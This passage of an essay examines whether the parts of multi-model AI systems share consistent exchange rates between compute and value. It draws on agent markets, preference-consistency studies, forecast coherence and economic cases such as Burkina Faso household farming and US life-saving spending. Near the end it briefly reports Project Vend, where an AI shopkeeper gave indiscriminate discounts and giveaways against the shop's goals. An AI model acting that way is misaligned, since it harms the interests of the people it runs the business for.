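All six models succeeded about equally often, but their estimates of their chances of success differed by more than 30 percentage points. Every model underestimated its token use, Gemini by a factor of 31. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may predict their own success and token use more accurately.

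The simulated auction shows why GPT-5.2 earned so little. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each model's bid as the price at which it would expect to break even, assuming a $2 penalty for failure:

bid = [token cost + 2(1 − *p*)] / *p*

Here *p* is the stated chance of success. Each auction had only one bidder, which won if its bid was below a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. Even if tokens were free, a model that forecast less than a two-thirds chance of success would bid more than $1 and lose. GPT-5.2's average forecast was below that threshold, and it won 5.4% of its auctions. If it had stated its actual success rate every time, it would have won roughly half. Gemini was overconfident, so it bid low and won 84.6%.

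When Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model its results on the other tasks, the average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true 79.0%. But the average profit hardly changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082. The forecasts still did not distinguish the tasks a model would fail from those it would complete.

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market in which the six models bid against each other for 50 of the tasks. The models solved 29 in one run and 23 in a repeat under nominally the same conditions. They solved 27 when a central model assigned the tasks, and GPT-5.2 alone solved 24. Because the two market runs differed so much, these figures don't show whether the market or central assignment is better. Gemini's overconfidence was more harmful in the live market, because Gemini won tasks that other models were better suited to. A single operator paid for all the tokens,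 so a bad bid wasted the operator's money.

These errors limit how well trade can correct divergent exchange rates. A subagent that expects to need 1,800 tokens but actually needs 56,000 will trade away tokens it should have kept. After enough swaps, all the parts may offer the same number of tokens for a test run, but those offers rest on estimates, and the real benefit of another run could still vary widely from part to part.

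One remedy is to correct the bids before using them. In *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), two models compete for each step of a problem based on their confidence and cost. When bids used the models' own confidence, the auction did worse than the better single model on four of five benchmarks. An auction tends to select the most overconfident bidder. After Zhou and colleagues adjusted each model's confidence to match its past record, the auction beat the better single model on all five benchmarks, by 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points.

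*Agora*, however, has no budgets or payments. Its models share one exchange rate between confidence and cost only because the operator imposes it, by choosing a number, β, that determines how much confidence the system will give up for a given saving. When Zhou and colleagues raised β from 0.001 to 0.5 on a visual mathematics test, the cheaper model's share of the work rose from 21.5% to 78.5%, and accuracy fell from 55.3% to 51.1%.

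Another remedy is to ask models for something that others can check. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each model submits a short plan instead of a price. A central rule estimates each plan's value and cost, partly from the other models' assessments, and cheaper models can revise their plans using examples from earlier auctions. Compared with always using the largest model, the system reduced that model's share of the work by 52% and total costs by 35%, and raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on search tasks and 2.7 on programming. The plans are evidently useful for deciding which model should do a task, but again the models don't pay each other.

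### Prices for work and prices for compute

Most of these studies measure success, cost and profit. They do not measure how much another thousand tokens would have added in each part, which we would need to know to say that the parts had reached a common exchange rate.

The parts also usually trade unfinished work with each other rather than compute, and they buy tokens from a provider at a fixed price. That price could work like the internal price λ if each part could choose how many tokens to buy. But a translator in these markets either performs its step or doesn't, so it can't choose to use more tokens on a difficult sentence than on an easy one.

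The third language-model market that Gemp and colleagues built, for olympiad mathematics, comes closest to a test. After one part writes a solution and another checks it, parts that offer to improve it bid against a "submitter", which bids to hand it in as it is. The system makes another attempt only when one of these parts outbids the submitter. The market solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 improvements per problem, compared with 71.8% when every solution was improved twice. A central model that decided when to continue solved 72.6% with an average of 0.24 improvements.

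This suggests that the bids directed compute to problems where it was useful. The parts don't need different goals for this to happen, though, and a single program that predicted the benefit of another attempt equally well could follow the same rule without payments.

### Agents with separate paymasters

In the experiments so far, the parts compete for money that comes from one task reward or one operator. Wolpert and Tumer note that giving the parts money to trade will help with some overall goals and hinder others.

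*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) comes closer to a market among parts with separate interests. Its 25 agents run on five different models, and each represents a separate client with its own tasks and budget. Agents may not do their own clients' work, so they must hire each other. An agent that does a job receives at least half the agreed price, and the agent that hired it decides how much of the rest to pay.

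When the agents traded, the value of a completed task minus its compute cost was 1.58 times as high as when they did their own work. This figure covers only completed tasks, so it could overstate the benefit if the market left more of the difficult ones undone. Arranging trades took so many tokens that single-task contracts were not viable, so Liu and colleagues bundled ten similar tasks into each contract.

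The payments were a poor guide to the quality of the work. Agents underpaid for 14% of adequate work, and payment for mediocre work correlated only weakly with its quality (0.16). An agent that isn't reliably paid for good work has less reason to spend compute on it, whatever the official price. When Liu and colleagues let the agents see which model they were dealing with, trade between different models fell sharply, without the expected improvement in quality or wealth. Replacing unsuccessful agents six times as fast reduced both quality and wealth.

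The agents have different clients but all want the same thing. Every client's reward follows the same formula, based on how many tokens a task normally takes and how often a standard model succeeds at it. None of the agents prefers one kind of finished work to another for its own sake, so this market has no equivalent of David and John's disagreement over anchovy.

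## How consistently language models and multi-model agents price things

The market experiments did not measure the parts' exchange rates. A more direct approach is to ask a language model what it prefers, many times and in many combinations, and check whether one set of values could explain all the answers.

Answers can conflict because of noise, framing effects or stable disagreement. Suppose we ask subagents A and B how many tokens a test run is worth. If A answers 40,000 and then 10,000 to the same question, the difference is noise. If A says it would spend 40,000 but its choices between packages imply 10,000, the difference is a framing effect. If A keeps answering 40,000 and B keeps answering 10,000 however we word the question, they have a stable disagreement. Averaging repeated answers removes noise but not framing effects, because the same wording pushes the answer the same way each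 time. Only a stable disagreement gives the subagents a lasting reason to trade.

### Exchange rates from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times with the options in both orders, and counted how often each option won.

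They then estimated a utility for each outcome. Their method treats the utility of outcome *x* as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), so the chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for *x* is higher by 1 and the variances sum to 1, the model should pick *x* 84% of the time.

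To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good and fitted a curve to the results:

utility of *N* units = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal. If *N* units of one good have utility ln(*N*) + 2.3 and *N* units of another have utility ln(*N*), one unit of the first is worth about ten of the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

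If the curves have different slopes, the rate depends on the quantity. If the curve is 2 ln(*N*) for the first good and ln(*N*) for the second, two units of the first are worth four of the second, but ten are worth a hundred. These rates also compare whole outcomes, whereas A's price for a test run is for one more run on top of those A already has.

To test whether models' preferences were consistent, the researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of cases, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. The larger a model was, the better its fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting, and the closer its utility for a gamble came to the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. When the largest models answered open-ended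 questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The design can hide two kinds of inconsistency. If a model always picks the first option, each option wins half the time once the researchers combine both orders, so the model looks indifferent. A forced choice also leaves no way to express a gap in preferences, where a system neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. The committee of A and B has such a gap, but if it had to reply "A" or "B", its answers would look like a preference or indifference.

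### Better options that win less often

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether improving an option makes a model choose it more often. They turned 100 of these outcomes into "ladders" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each, with the options in both orders. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven versions of one outcome beat one outside statement. A curve passed if the win rate never fell as the versions became more desirable.

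| Model | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Curves that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning before answering helped every size of GPT-5.4, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Larger models did not consistently do better. The middle GPT-5.4 model beat the largest one in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60.0% without reasoning.

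When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same outcome directly, it chose the better one 99% of the time, with or without reasoning. Its preferences conflicted only when the comparisons involved a third statement, so the failures don't mean that the models misunderstood the ladders.

Such a clash is exploitable only if it creates a cycle of preferences. Suppose the model prefers the fourth version to an outside statement 70% of the time and the fifth version to the same statement 65% of the time. There is no cycle, because the model usually prefers both versions to the statement. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the model would usually prefer the fourth version to the statement, the statement to the fifth version, and the fifth version to the fourth. The test counts both cases as failures.

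Most of the failures were probably small. On average, the best-fitting curve that never fell accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates, and 77% of the curves had a statistically reliable upward trend. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not distinguish between some neighbouring versions. A curve also passes if it is flat, as when the outside statement beats all seven versions. This probably helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average win rate barely rose from the worst version to the best.

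### Two ways to ask for a dollar value

Exchange rates depend on how much a model values something, which "A" or "B" answers show only indirectly. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for dollar amounts instead. Each model read a short description of a person, such as a traveller who mainly wants a short trip but still cares about price, and estimated what that person would pay for flights, apartments or hotel rooms. The answers concern somebody else's values, but a subagent that shops for a user relies on such estimates.

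The researchers used two kinds of question. An item question asks for the most the person would pay for one item. A pair question shows two offers with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

If the benefit of an offer is the item's value minus its price, the two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose one flight costs $300 and another $400, and a model estimates that the person would pay up to $350 for the first and $500 for the second. The benefits are $50 and $100, so the second flight could cost $50 more before the person became indifferent. If the model answers the pair question with $20, the two answers differ by $30, or about 9% of the average price.

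The other test uses only pair questions. If the second offer is $30 better than the first, and the third is $40 better than the second, the third should be $70 better than the first. Suppose the model's answer is $50 when it compares the first and third directly. A system that traded on these answers would pay $70 to move from the first offer to the third in two steps, then accept $50 to move straight back to the first, losing $20.

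Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to separate lasting gaps from noise. They also looked for the single set of item values that best explained all the answers. No model's answers fitted such a set in all nine combinations of product and personal description. Five models failed in all nine, and Qwen 3.6 failed in four. The table gives the typical error left after the best fit, as a share of the listed price, and the results of the two tests. A reversal means the item questions favoured one offer and the pair question reliably favoured the other.

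| Model | Error: flights / apartments / hotels | Two-step test failed | Item-and-pair test failed | Reversals, item-and-pair test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% / 1.6% / 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% / 2.0% / 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% / 2.2% / 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% / 3.2% / 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
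| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% / 6.1% / 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% / 2.8% / 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The failure rates don't reliably show how large the gaps are. Qwen failed least often but had the largest errors for flights and hotels. Its answers must have varied more from call to call, which makes a lasting gap harder to prove. Claude Opus 4.8 often failed the two-step test, although its errors were mostly modest.

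The hotel errors are hard to compare with the others because the hotel questions included half-star rooms at $1,000 a night, and the fit used only three item values for 23 answers, compared with 19 values for 38 answers for flights. Ford and colleagues point out that people also give inconsistent dollar values, and that nobody has yet asked them the same questions.

Changing the order of the options can also affect how much a model values them. In Buchanan and Foster (2026), *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, twelve models chose between investments with a stated expected return and level of risk. For models with public weights, the researchers read the score the model gave each possible reply before choosing one, so random variation in the replies did not affect the results. The models almost never chose an investment that was worse on both return and risk, and their rankings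 contained almost no cycles. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change its score, and adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two over the other.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but the strength of those preferences is not. This would explain why Mazeika and colleagues found very few preference cycles while Ford and colleagues found large gaps in dollar values. An exchange rate measures strength, so a model can rank its options consistently and still have no steady exchange rate.

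### Bets that lose whatever happens

A part's exchange rate also depends on its forecasts, so two parts that value an outcome equally can have different rates. Suppose A and B both value finding a certain fault at 80,000 tokens. If A estimates that a test run has a one-in-two chance of finding it and B estimates one in eight, the run is worth 40,000 tokens to A and 10,000 to B.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistencies in models' prices by how much a bettor could profit from them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money for one side whatever happens. The researchers gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session and treated the answers as prices at which the model would buy or sell bets.

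In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall and 0.3833 to a small rise, but 0.8167 to a return in either range. A bettor could buy the first two bets for 0.7833 and sell the combined bet for 0.8167. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.0334. Divided across the three bets, the guaranteed profit is about 0.011 per unit staked.

The bettor's average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked against GPT-OSS 120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. The models that lost less to the bettor also tended to forecast more accurately. But a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow.

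Andrews and Sarkar then looked for the causes in GPT-OSS 120B, the most consistent of the 15. It gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging its answers helped only a little. Adding irrelevant notes to the question had a much larger effect. Most of these notes, such as that the asker had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%, increased the bettor's profit, in some cases about tenfold. When the model answered all 14 questions about a stock together, the profit almost disappeared. Much of this model's inconsistency therefore came from answering related questions separately, which is also how many composite systems divide up their work.

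### Consistent parts in an inconsistent system

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies what happens when a system assembles a forecast from several models. Because the study concerns probabilities rather than values, it shows whether the parts of a system agree about what will happen, but cannot show whether they value the same thing differently.

In one example, a system had to forecast whether the largest stock market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026 would be in infrastructure, model labs, applications or another category. Four specialists, each running on a different model, each answered a yes-or-no question about one category. Their probabilities were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50, although exactly one of the four outcomes must happen.

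Suppose each specialist would pay the probability it gave, in dollars, for a ticket that pays $1 if its category wins. The system would then spend $2.50 on four tickets that pay $1 in total, losing $1.50 whatever happened. None of the specialists could have noticed the mistake by checking its own answer, and the same was true of the department heads in the hospital example.

Kotawala proves that consistent parts guarantee a consistent system only if no logical rule connects one part's questions to another's. The main experiment measured how often combined answers break such rules, using 1,876 sets of linked questions and four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B). Kotawala first adjusted each model's forecasts within each set to obey the rules of probability, then took the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model, so any remaining violation had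 to come from mixing the models.

The mixed forecasts broke a rule in 94% of the sets where exactly one of several outcomes must happen, and in 66% of the pairs of opposite outcomes. They also broke a rule in 43% of the sets that linked the chances of two events to the chance of at least one happening, and in 33% of the sets that linked them to the chance of both happening.

A newer group of models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, broke the rule no less often, in 97.8% of the sets with exactly one outcome, but the average violation was 39% smaller.

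Most of this evidence comes from simulated systems that assigned questions at random. In a smaller test, a planning model chose which specialist answered each question and wrote that specialist's instructions. This halved the average violation, but all 20 sets still broke the rule.

### What the clashes cost and how to repair them

Kotawala estimated how much a bettor loses by relying on the system's forecasts when dividing a stake among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Correcting the forecasts first improved the bettor's results by an average of 0.115 nats (natural logarithmic units) per bet over 1,770 bets. This is equivalent to multiplying the payoff by *e*^0.115, a gain of about 12%.

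The loss almost vanished for bettors whose method already corrected inconsistent probabilities. On the 1,252 bets with exactly one winning outcome, Kotawala found that correcting the forecasts gained the proportional bettor 0.168 nats but gained these bettors only 0.006, an improvement of less than 1% that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The loss therefore depends heavily on how the forecasts are used, and an orchestrator that checks whether the probabilities add up can avoid most of it.

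The most reliable repair was projection, a simple arithmetic method that finds the nearest set of probabilities that satisfies the rules. In the example of the four specialists, the total is 1.50 too high, so projection subtracts 0.375 from each answer. This leaves 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335, which add up to 1.

Kotawala compared projection with three other repairs on sets with exactly one outcome. The size of a violation, 0.75 in the example, is the straight-line distance between the system's answers and the nearest consistent ones.

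| Repair | Average violation, before | Average violation, after | Sets it made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving specialists web search results | 0.260 | 0.283 | 67% |
| Telling specialists about the full set of outcomes | 0.260 | 0.066 | 17% |
| Having another model combine the answers | 0.214 | 0.028 | 7% |
| Projection | 0.214 | 0 | none |

Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours projection, because the method was given the logical rules explicitly while the models had to infer them. Many working systems have no such list of rules. The best planning model, which could question specialists repeatedly before submitting a forecast, also removed every violation, but it needed nearly seven calls per outcome, compared with one for projection. Averaging would also work if every model answered every question and each model's own answers were consistent, but the system would then no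 longer save anything by dividing up the questions.

A consistent forecast can still be wrong. Projection cut the infrastructure specialist's estimate from 0.39 to 0.015 only because the other three answers were so high. On average, projection made forecasts more accurate for three of the four kinds of question set, but it made no clear difference for sets about the chance of at least one of two events.

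### Which designs can detect disagreement between parts

A total of 2.50 could reflect disagreement among the specialists or a framing effect. A model that sees one category on its own may overestimate it, so four copies of that model could give a total far above 1 without disagreeing. To test this, Kotawala showed specialists the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and each other's earlier answers. The average violation fell from 0.519 to 0.298 on 20 sets. Some of the original gap therefore came from answering in isolation, although the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the rule from that of seeing the other answers.

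The main experiment comes closer to isolating disagreement, because each model's forecasts already obeyed the rules before Kotawala mixed them. Random error does not explain the violations. In a check with three of the models, the violations stayed the same size when the number of answers per question rose from 8 to 32, which should have roughly halved any random error in the models' averages. When Kotawala mixed four runs of one model, the average violation was 22% to 60% as large as with different models.

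In a further check with random variation turned off, mixing four runs of one model still produced violations, which Kotawala takes as evidence against noise. But mixing identical, consistent forecasts cannot break a rule, so either the runs still differed or their forecasts were inconsistent to begin with. The mixtures of different models are stronger evidence of stable disagreement.

The other studies were not designed to find disagreement inside a system:

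| Study | Noise | Framing effects | Stable disagreement between parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | measured as spread in the answers | hidden by averaging over option order | not tested |
| Ajayi and colleagues | limited by settings that reduce randomness | not separated from inconsistent values | not tested |
| Ford and colleagues | separated by repeating questions | detected | not tested |
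| Buchanan and Foster | avoided in models with public weights | detected | differences between models only |
| Andrews and Sarkar | separated by repeating questions | detected | not tested |
| Kotawala | separated by adding more answers | partly detected | detected, for probabilities only |

None of these studies involved asking the parts of one system what they would give up for the same resource. The closest evidence about values comes from comparing separate models, and it is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resembled each other more than those of smaller ones, so subagents built on different large models may agree about many things. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models avoided risk, but the degree varied between developers.

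Such differences could give subagents different exchange rates between risk and return. Suppose each subagent scores an investment by taking its expected return in percent and subtracting *k* times the square of its standard deviation, a measure of risk. One investment has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10, and another has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20. A subagent with *k* = 0.01 scores them 4 and 8 and chooses the second, while one with *k* = 0.03 scores them 2 and 0 and chooses the first.

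A developer may be able to remove this kind of difference without trading between the parts. Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight model to have several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

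## Losses measured in households, public agencies, firms and an AI-run shop

None of these studies measured what a working system loses when its parts have different exchange rates. Economists have estimated such losses in farming households and public health programmes, where people or agencies could gain from a swap but do not make it. They have also asked whether a group that does seem to trade well behaves like a single maximiser.

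### Husbands' and wives' plots in Burkina Faso

In many African households, husbands and wives farm separate plots, and each makes most of the decisions about their own plots. Udry (1995), in *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, used this to test whether households put their labour and manure where they add most to the harvest. The data cover 150 households in six villages in Burkina Faso from 1981 to 1983. Interviewers visited about every ten days and recorded the work, manure and harvest on each of 4,655 plots.

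The test applies the equal-gain condition. If a husband and wife grow millet on similar plots in the same year, the two plots should have equal yields. Otherwise, one of them could do some work on the other's plot, and they could share the extra grain.

Udry compared men's and women's plots planted with the same crop in the same household and year, adjusting for plot size, soil, slope and location. Women's plots yielded less, by more than 30% of the average yield. The gap was 47% for white sorghum and 26% even for the vegetable crops in which women specialise. In simple averages, women's plots produced about a third more per hectare, because they were much smaller, small plots had higher yields, and women grew a different mix of crops.

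Women's plots yielded less because they received less labor and manure. Men and children worked far fewer hours per hectare on women's plots than on similar men's plots. Almost all the manure went to men's plots, although each extra load on the same plot raises its yield by less than the one before.

On the features the survey recorded, women's plots were as good as men's or better, though Udry concedes that unrecorded differences in the soil could play a part in the gap. The gap also persisted on plots within 100 metres of home, where walking time could not explain it, and Udry found no reliable difference in how well men and women turned labour and manure into crops. A broader check showed no clear sign of waste, since yields varied barely more among plots of different household members than among plots of one person. Udry answers that this check tests for every kind of misallocation at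 once, so it could easily miss one that follows gender.

Udry used an estimated formula for how land, labour and manure produce crops to calculate that a better division of the same inputs would raise output on the affected plots by an average of 5.89%. The version published in 1996 puts the loss at about 6%. *Gender Differentials in Farm Productivity* (Alderman, Hoddinott and colleagues, including Udry, 1995) puts the possible gain at 10 to 20%. All these figures depend on the formula, which Udry advises treating with caution because farmers choose their inputs knowing things about their plots that a researcher does not.

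The loss is much smaller than the yield gap partly because women's plots averaged only 0.1 hectares, compared with 0.74 for men's. Moving labour also brings less benefit as the yields converge. Villages lost more than households did, since a better division of inputs among different households' plots would have raised village output by 13%.

Udry suggests several obstacles to trade between husband and wife. A farmer's claim to land weakens when somebody else uses it, so a wife who kept lending a plot to her husband might lose it. Work is hard to monitor, and couples in several African countries argue over how much work a wife has done on her husband's fields. A husband has no financial asset to offer his wife in exchange for her land. Households may do better than villages because their members share some benefits and care about each other, which gives a husband a reason to work on his wife's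 plot without pay.

The risk of losing a loan should be easier to remove in software with one operator, who can record that one subagent lent another a test run and make the borrower return it. But the risk would return if the operator cut the budget of any subagent that had something to spare. Monitoring is harder, because a subagent can use tokens without doing useful work.

### Couples who bargain without waste

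Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, asked whether couples shop like one maximiser or like two people who bargain efficiently. Purchases would respond differently to prices in each case.

A shopper who maximises a single utility function must respond symmetrically to small price changes. Suppose the price of tea rises slightly and the shopper receives just enough money to be as well off as before. If each extra cent on the price of tea makes them buy three more packets of coffee a year, then each extra cent on the price of coffee, with the same kind of compensation, must make them buy three more packets of tea a year.

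In a couple, a price change may also affect who has more say. If a higher tea price strengthens the partner who prefers coffee, the couple might buy four more packets of coffee instead of three. Efficient bargaining allows such departures from symmetry, but they must fit a single pattern across all goods. This is because the balance of power between two people is a single number, and a given shift in it changes the shopping basket in the same proportions, whichever price caused the shift.

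Browning and Chiappori tested both predictions on surveys of household spending in Canada. Single people's purchases were consistent with symmetry, but couples' purchases fit only the weaker pattern that efficient bargaining allows.

Udry describes a related test that uses incomes instead of prices. If a couple has one fixed score, their spending should not depend on which partner earns an extra dollar. If they bargain efficiently, it can, but only through the balance of power between them. Suppose total spending stays the same, and an extra $1,000 in the wife's income raises spending on her clothes by $30 and lowers spending on restaurants by $10. If an extra $1,000 in the husband's income lowers spending on her clothes by $15, efficient bargaining implies that it must raise spending on restaurants by $5, so that the ratio of the wife's income effect to the husband's is the same for both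 goods. According to Udry, tests on Canadian and Taiwanese data rejected the single score but not efficient bargaining.

These couples resemble the market of Alice and Bob, where neither could gain from further trade but the weights on them could still change. They are a real example of parts that seem to avoid waste without becoming one maximiser. But a test can miss waste, and spending surveys contain little information about who does the housework. These limits may also explain why couples can appear efficient as shoppers but not as farmers. Dividing money also requires much less monitoring than dividing labour.

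Partners also deal with each other for years, so each has a reason to keep a bargain. Many subagents exist for only one task and lack that reason, so their operator would need to supply one, for instance by enforcing agreements or recording who broke them.

### What Americans pay for a year of life

The hospital that bought one life for $1,000,000 and refused another for $100 was invented, but real differences can be even larger. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995) collected published cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

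In *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the NCPA, an American think tank, Tengs compared the cost of measures with how widely the country used them:

| Measure | Cost per year of life saved | Share in place |
|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell screening for Black newborns | $236 | 80% |
| Heart transplants | $158,000 | about 55% |
| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million | 3% |
| Radiation controls at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million | 100% |

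Screening the remaining newborns would have cost about $45,000 a year and saved 192 years of life, while the same amount spent at the phosphorus plants saved about three days of life.

Tengs estimated that the country spent $21.4 billion a year on 185 measures with national data, and that these saved 592,000 years of life. The same money could have saved 1,230,000 years if it had gone only to measures costing less than about $600,000 per year of life saved. This cut-off serves as the shadow price λ.

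Tengs also looked at ten measures on which the country spent $210 million to save 7,645 years of life. Ranking them by cost per year of life would have saved 9,325 years. The cruder rule of paying first for the measures that affect the most people would have captured much of that gain, saving 8,999 years.

Tengs and John Graham published a version of the larger calculation in 1996, and estimated that better spending could save 60,200 more lives a year. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) gives strong reasons to doubt this number. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put into effect only 11 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185 studied. Yet Tengs stated that the study treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unused. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 rules that were never in force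 as at least partly in place, so it may have reallocated money that nobody was spending.

Tengs replied that measures the EPA never adopted might still have been in use to some extent, according to the experts the researchers interviewed. Heinzerling infers that the study assumed companies had adopted them voluntarily, and finds this implausible because the measures were expensive and most of the benefit would have gone to other people. Some measures also appeared several times with different costs, including the phosphorus controls, which appeared five times. Tengs and Graham did not publish which measures they counted as in place, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the gain would remain after a correction.

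Graham (2008), in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, responds that such a comparison has to include both measures in use and measures not in use, because otherwise there would be either no money to move or nowhere better to move it. That is true, but it does not answer the objection that the study moved money from rules that were never in force.

The size of the loss also depends on using years of life as the common measure. Tengs and Graham left out non-fatal illness and damage to nature. An agency that cares about preventing these could pay more per year of life without wasting money. Tengs and Graham also discounted future years by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. This lowers the value of preventing cancers that appear decades after exposure.

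If the estimates are roughly right, no single environmental regulator could have prevented most of the loss. Heinzerling reports that over half of the possible gain was in medicine, and that less than 2% could have come from moving money among the EPA's programmes.

Moving money between agencies is difficult partly because much of it is not theirs. Companies pay most of the cost of complying with safety rules, and no existing mechanism transfers a chemical company's savings to a clinic. Agencies also have separate legal duties, and Graham argues that public fears and interest groups influence which hazards agencies tackle first.

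Graham proposes "risk trading", in which a company could ask to replace a required measure with one that saves more lives. In 1996 Congress allowed a limited version, which let states accept some extra cancer risk from radon, a radioactive gas, in drinking water in exchange for a larger reduction in the risk from radon in indoor air. Graham complained in 2008 that the EPA had been slow to implement the scheme.

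These trades can also leave some people worse off. Moving money from phosphorus plants to newborns would slightly raise the risk to people near the plants and give them nothing in return. Graham accepts this and asks instead that total gains exceed total losses, both for society as a whole and among the poor. The transfer would be a Pareto improvement only if the people near the plants were compensated.

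A single operator who owns every subagent's budget can move tokens between subagents without a change in the law. Subagents are more like public agencies when different customers pay for them, because the operator may have no right to spend one customer's tokens on another customer's task.

### Headquarters and divisions

A large firm is closer to a system with one operator, because its headquarters can usually move money between divisions without their consent. Economists call this an internal capital market, although headquarters normally allocates the money and the divisions do not trade with each other.

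Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argues that headquarters' authority to move money from weaker projects to stronger ones can be valuable when a firm cannot raise enough to fund all its good projects. A bank lending to a single division could not do this. Headquarters only needs to judge which projects are better than others. Stein's model suggests this may work best when headquarters oversees a small number of related projects.

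Evidence from American firms is less favourable. Shin and Stulz (1998), in *Are Internal Capital Markets Efficient?*, found that a division's investment depended much more on its own cash flow than on that of the firm's other divisions. When the other divisions had more cash, the divisions with the best opportunities did not benefit more than the rest, although they should have if headquarters were directing money to the best opportunities.

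*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) found that diversified firms misallocated more of their investment when their divisions had more unequal opportunities. Investors also valued these firms less. In the paper's model, headquarters has limited power over division managers, who may protect their own division even when this hurts the firm. Giving extra money to a weak division can make its manager more willing to cooperate, so some of the apparent waste may prevent a worse conflict.

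Both studies have to estimate a division's opportunities from the market value of independent firms in the same industry. This can make a sensible decision look wasteful, because headquarters may know that its division is unlike those firms. The results are evidence that money does not flow freely to its best use, but they do not include an estimate of the loss comparable to the 6% of farm output in Burkina Faso.

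An orchestrator is in a stronger position than a firm's headquarters if its subagents cannot refuse to cooperate. It still has to decide which subagents should get the tokens they request, and the models in *MarketBench* were poor at predicting which tasks they could complete.

### A shop with an AI chief executive

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from 2025, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. It gave discounts indiscriminately and gave away too many items.

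For the second phase, Anthropic made another agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive. Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed approval and that nothing could sell at a margin below 50%. The two agents seem to have had divergent exchange rates, with Claudius willing to give up more profit than Cash to please a customer.

The results do not establish that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

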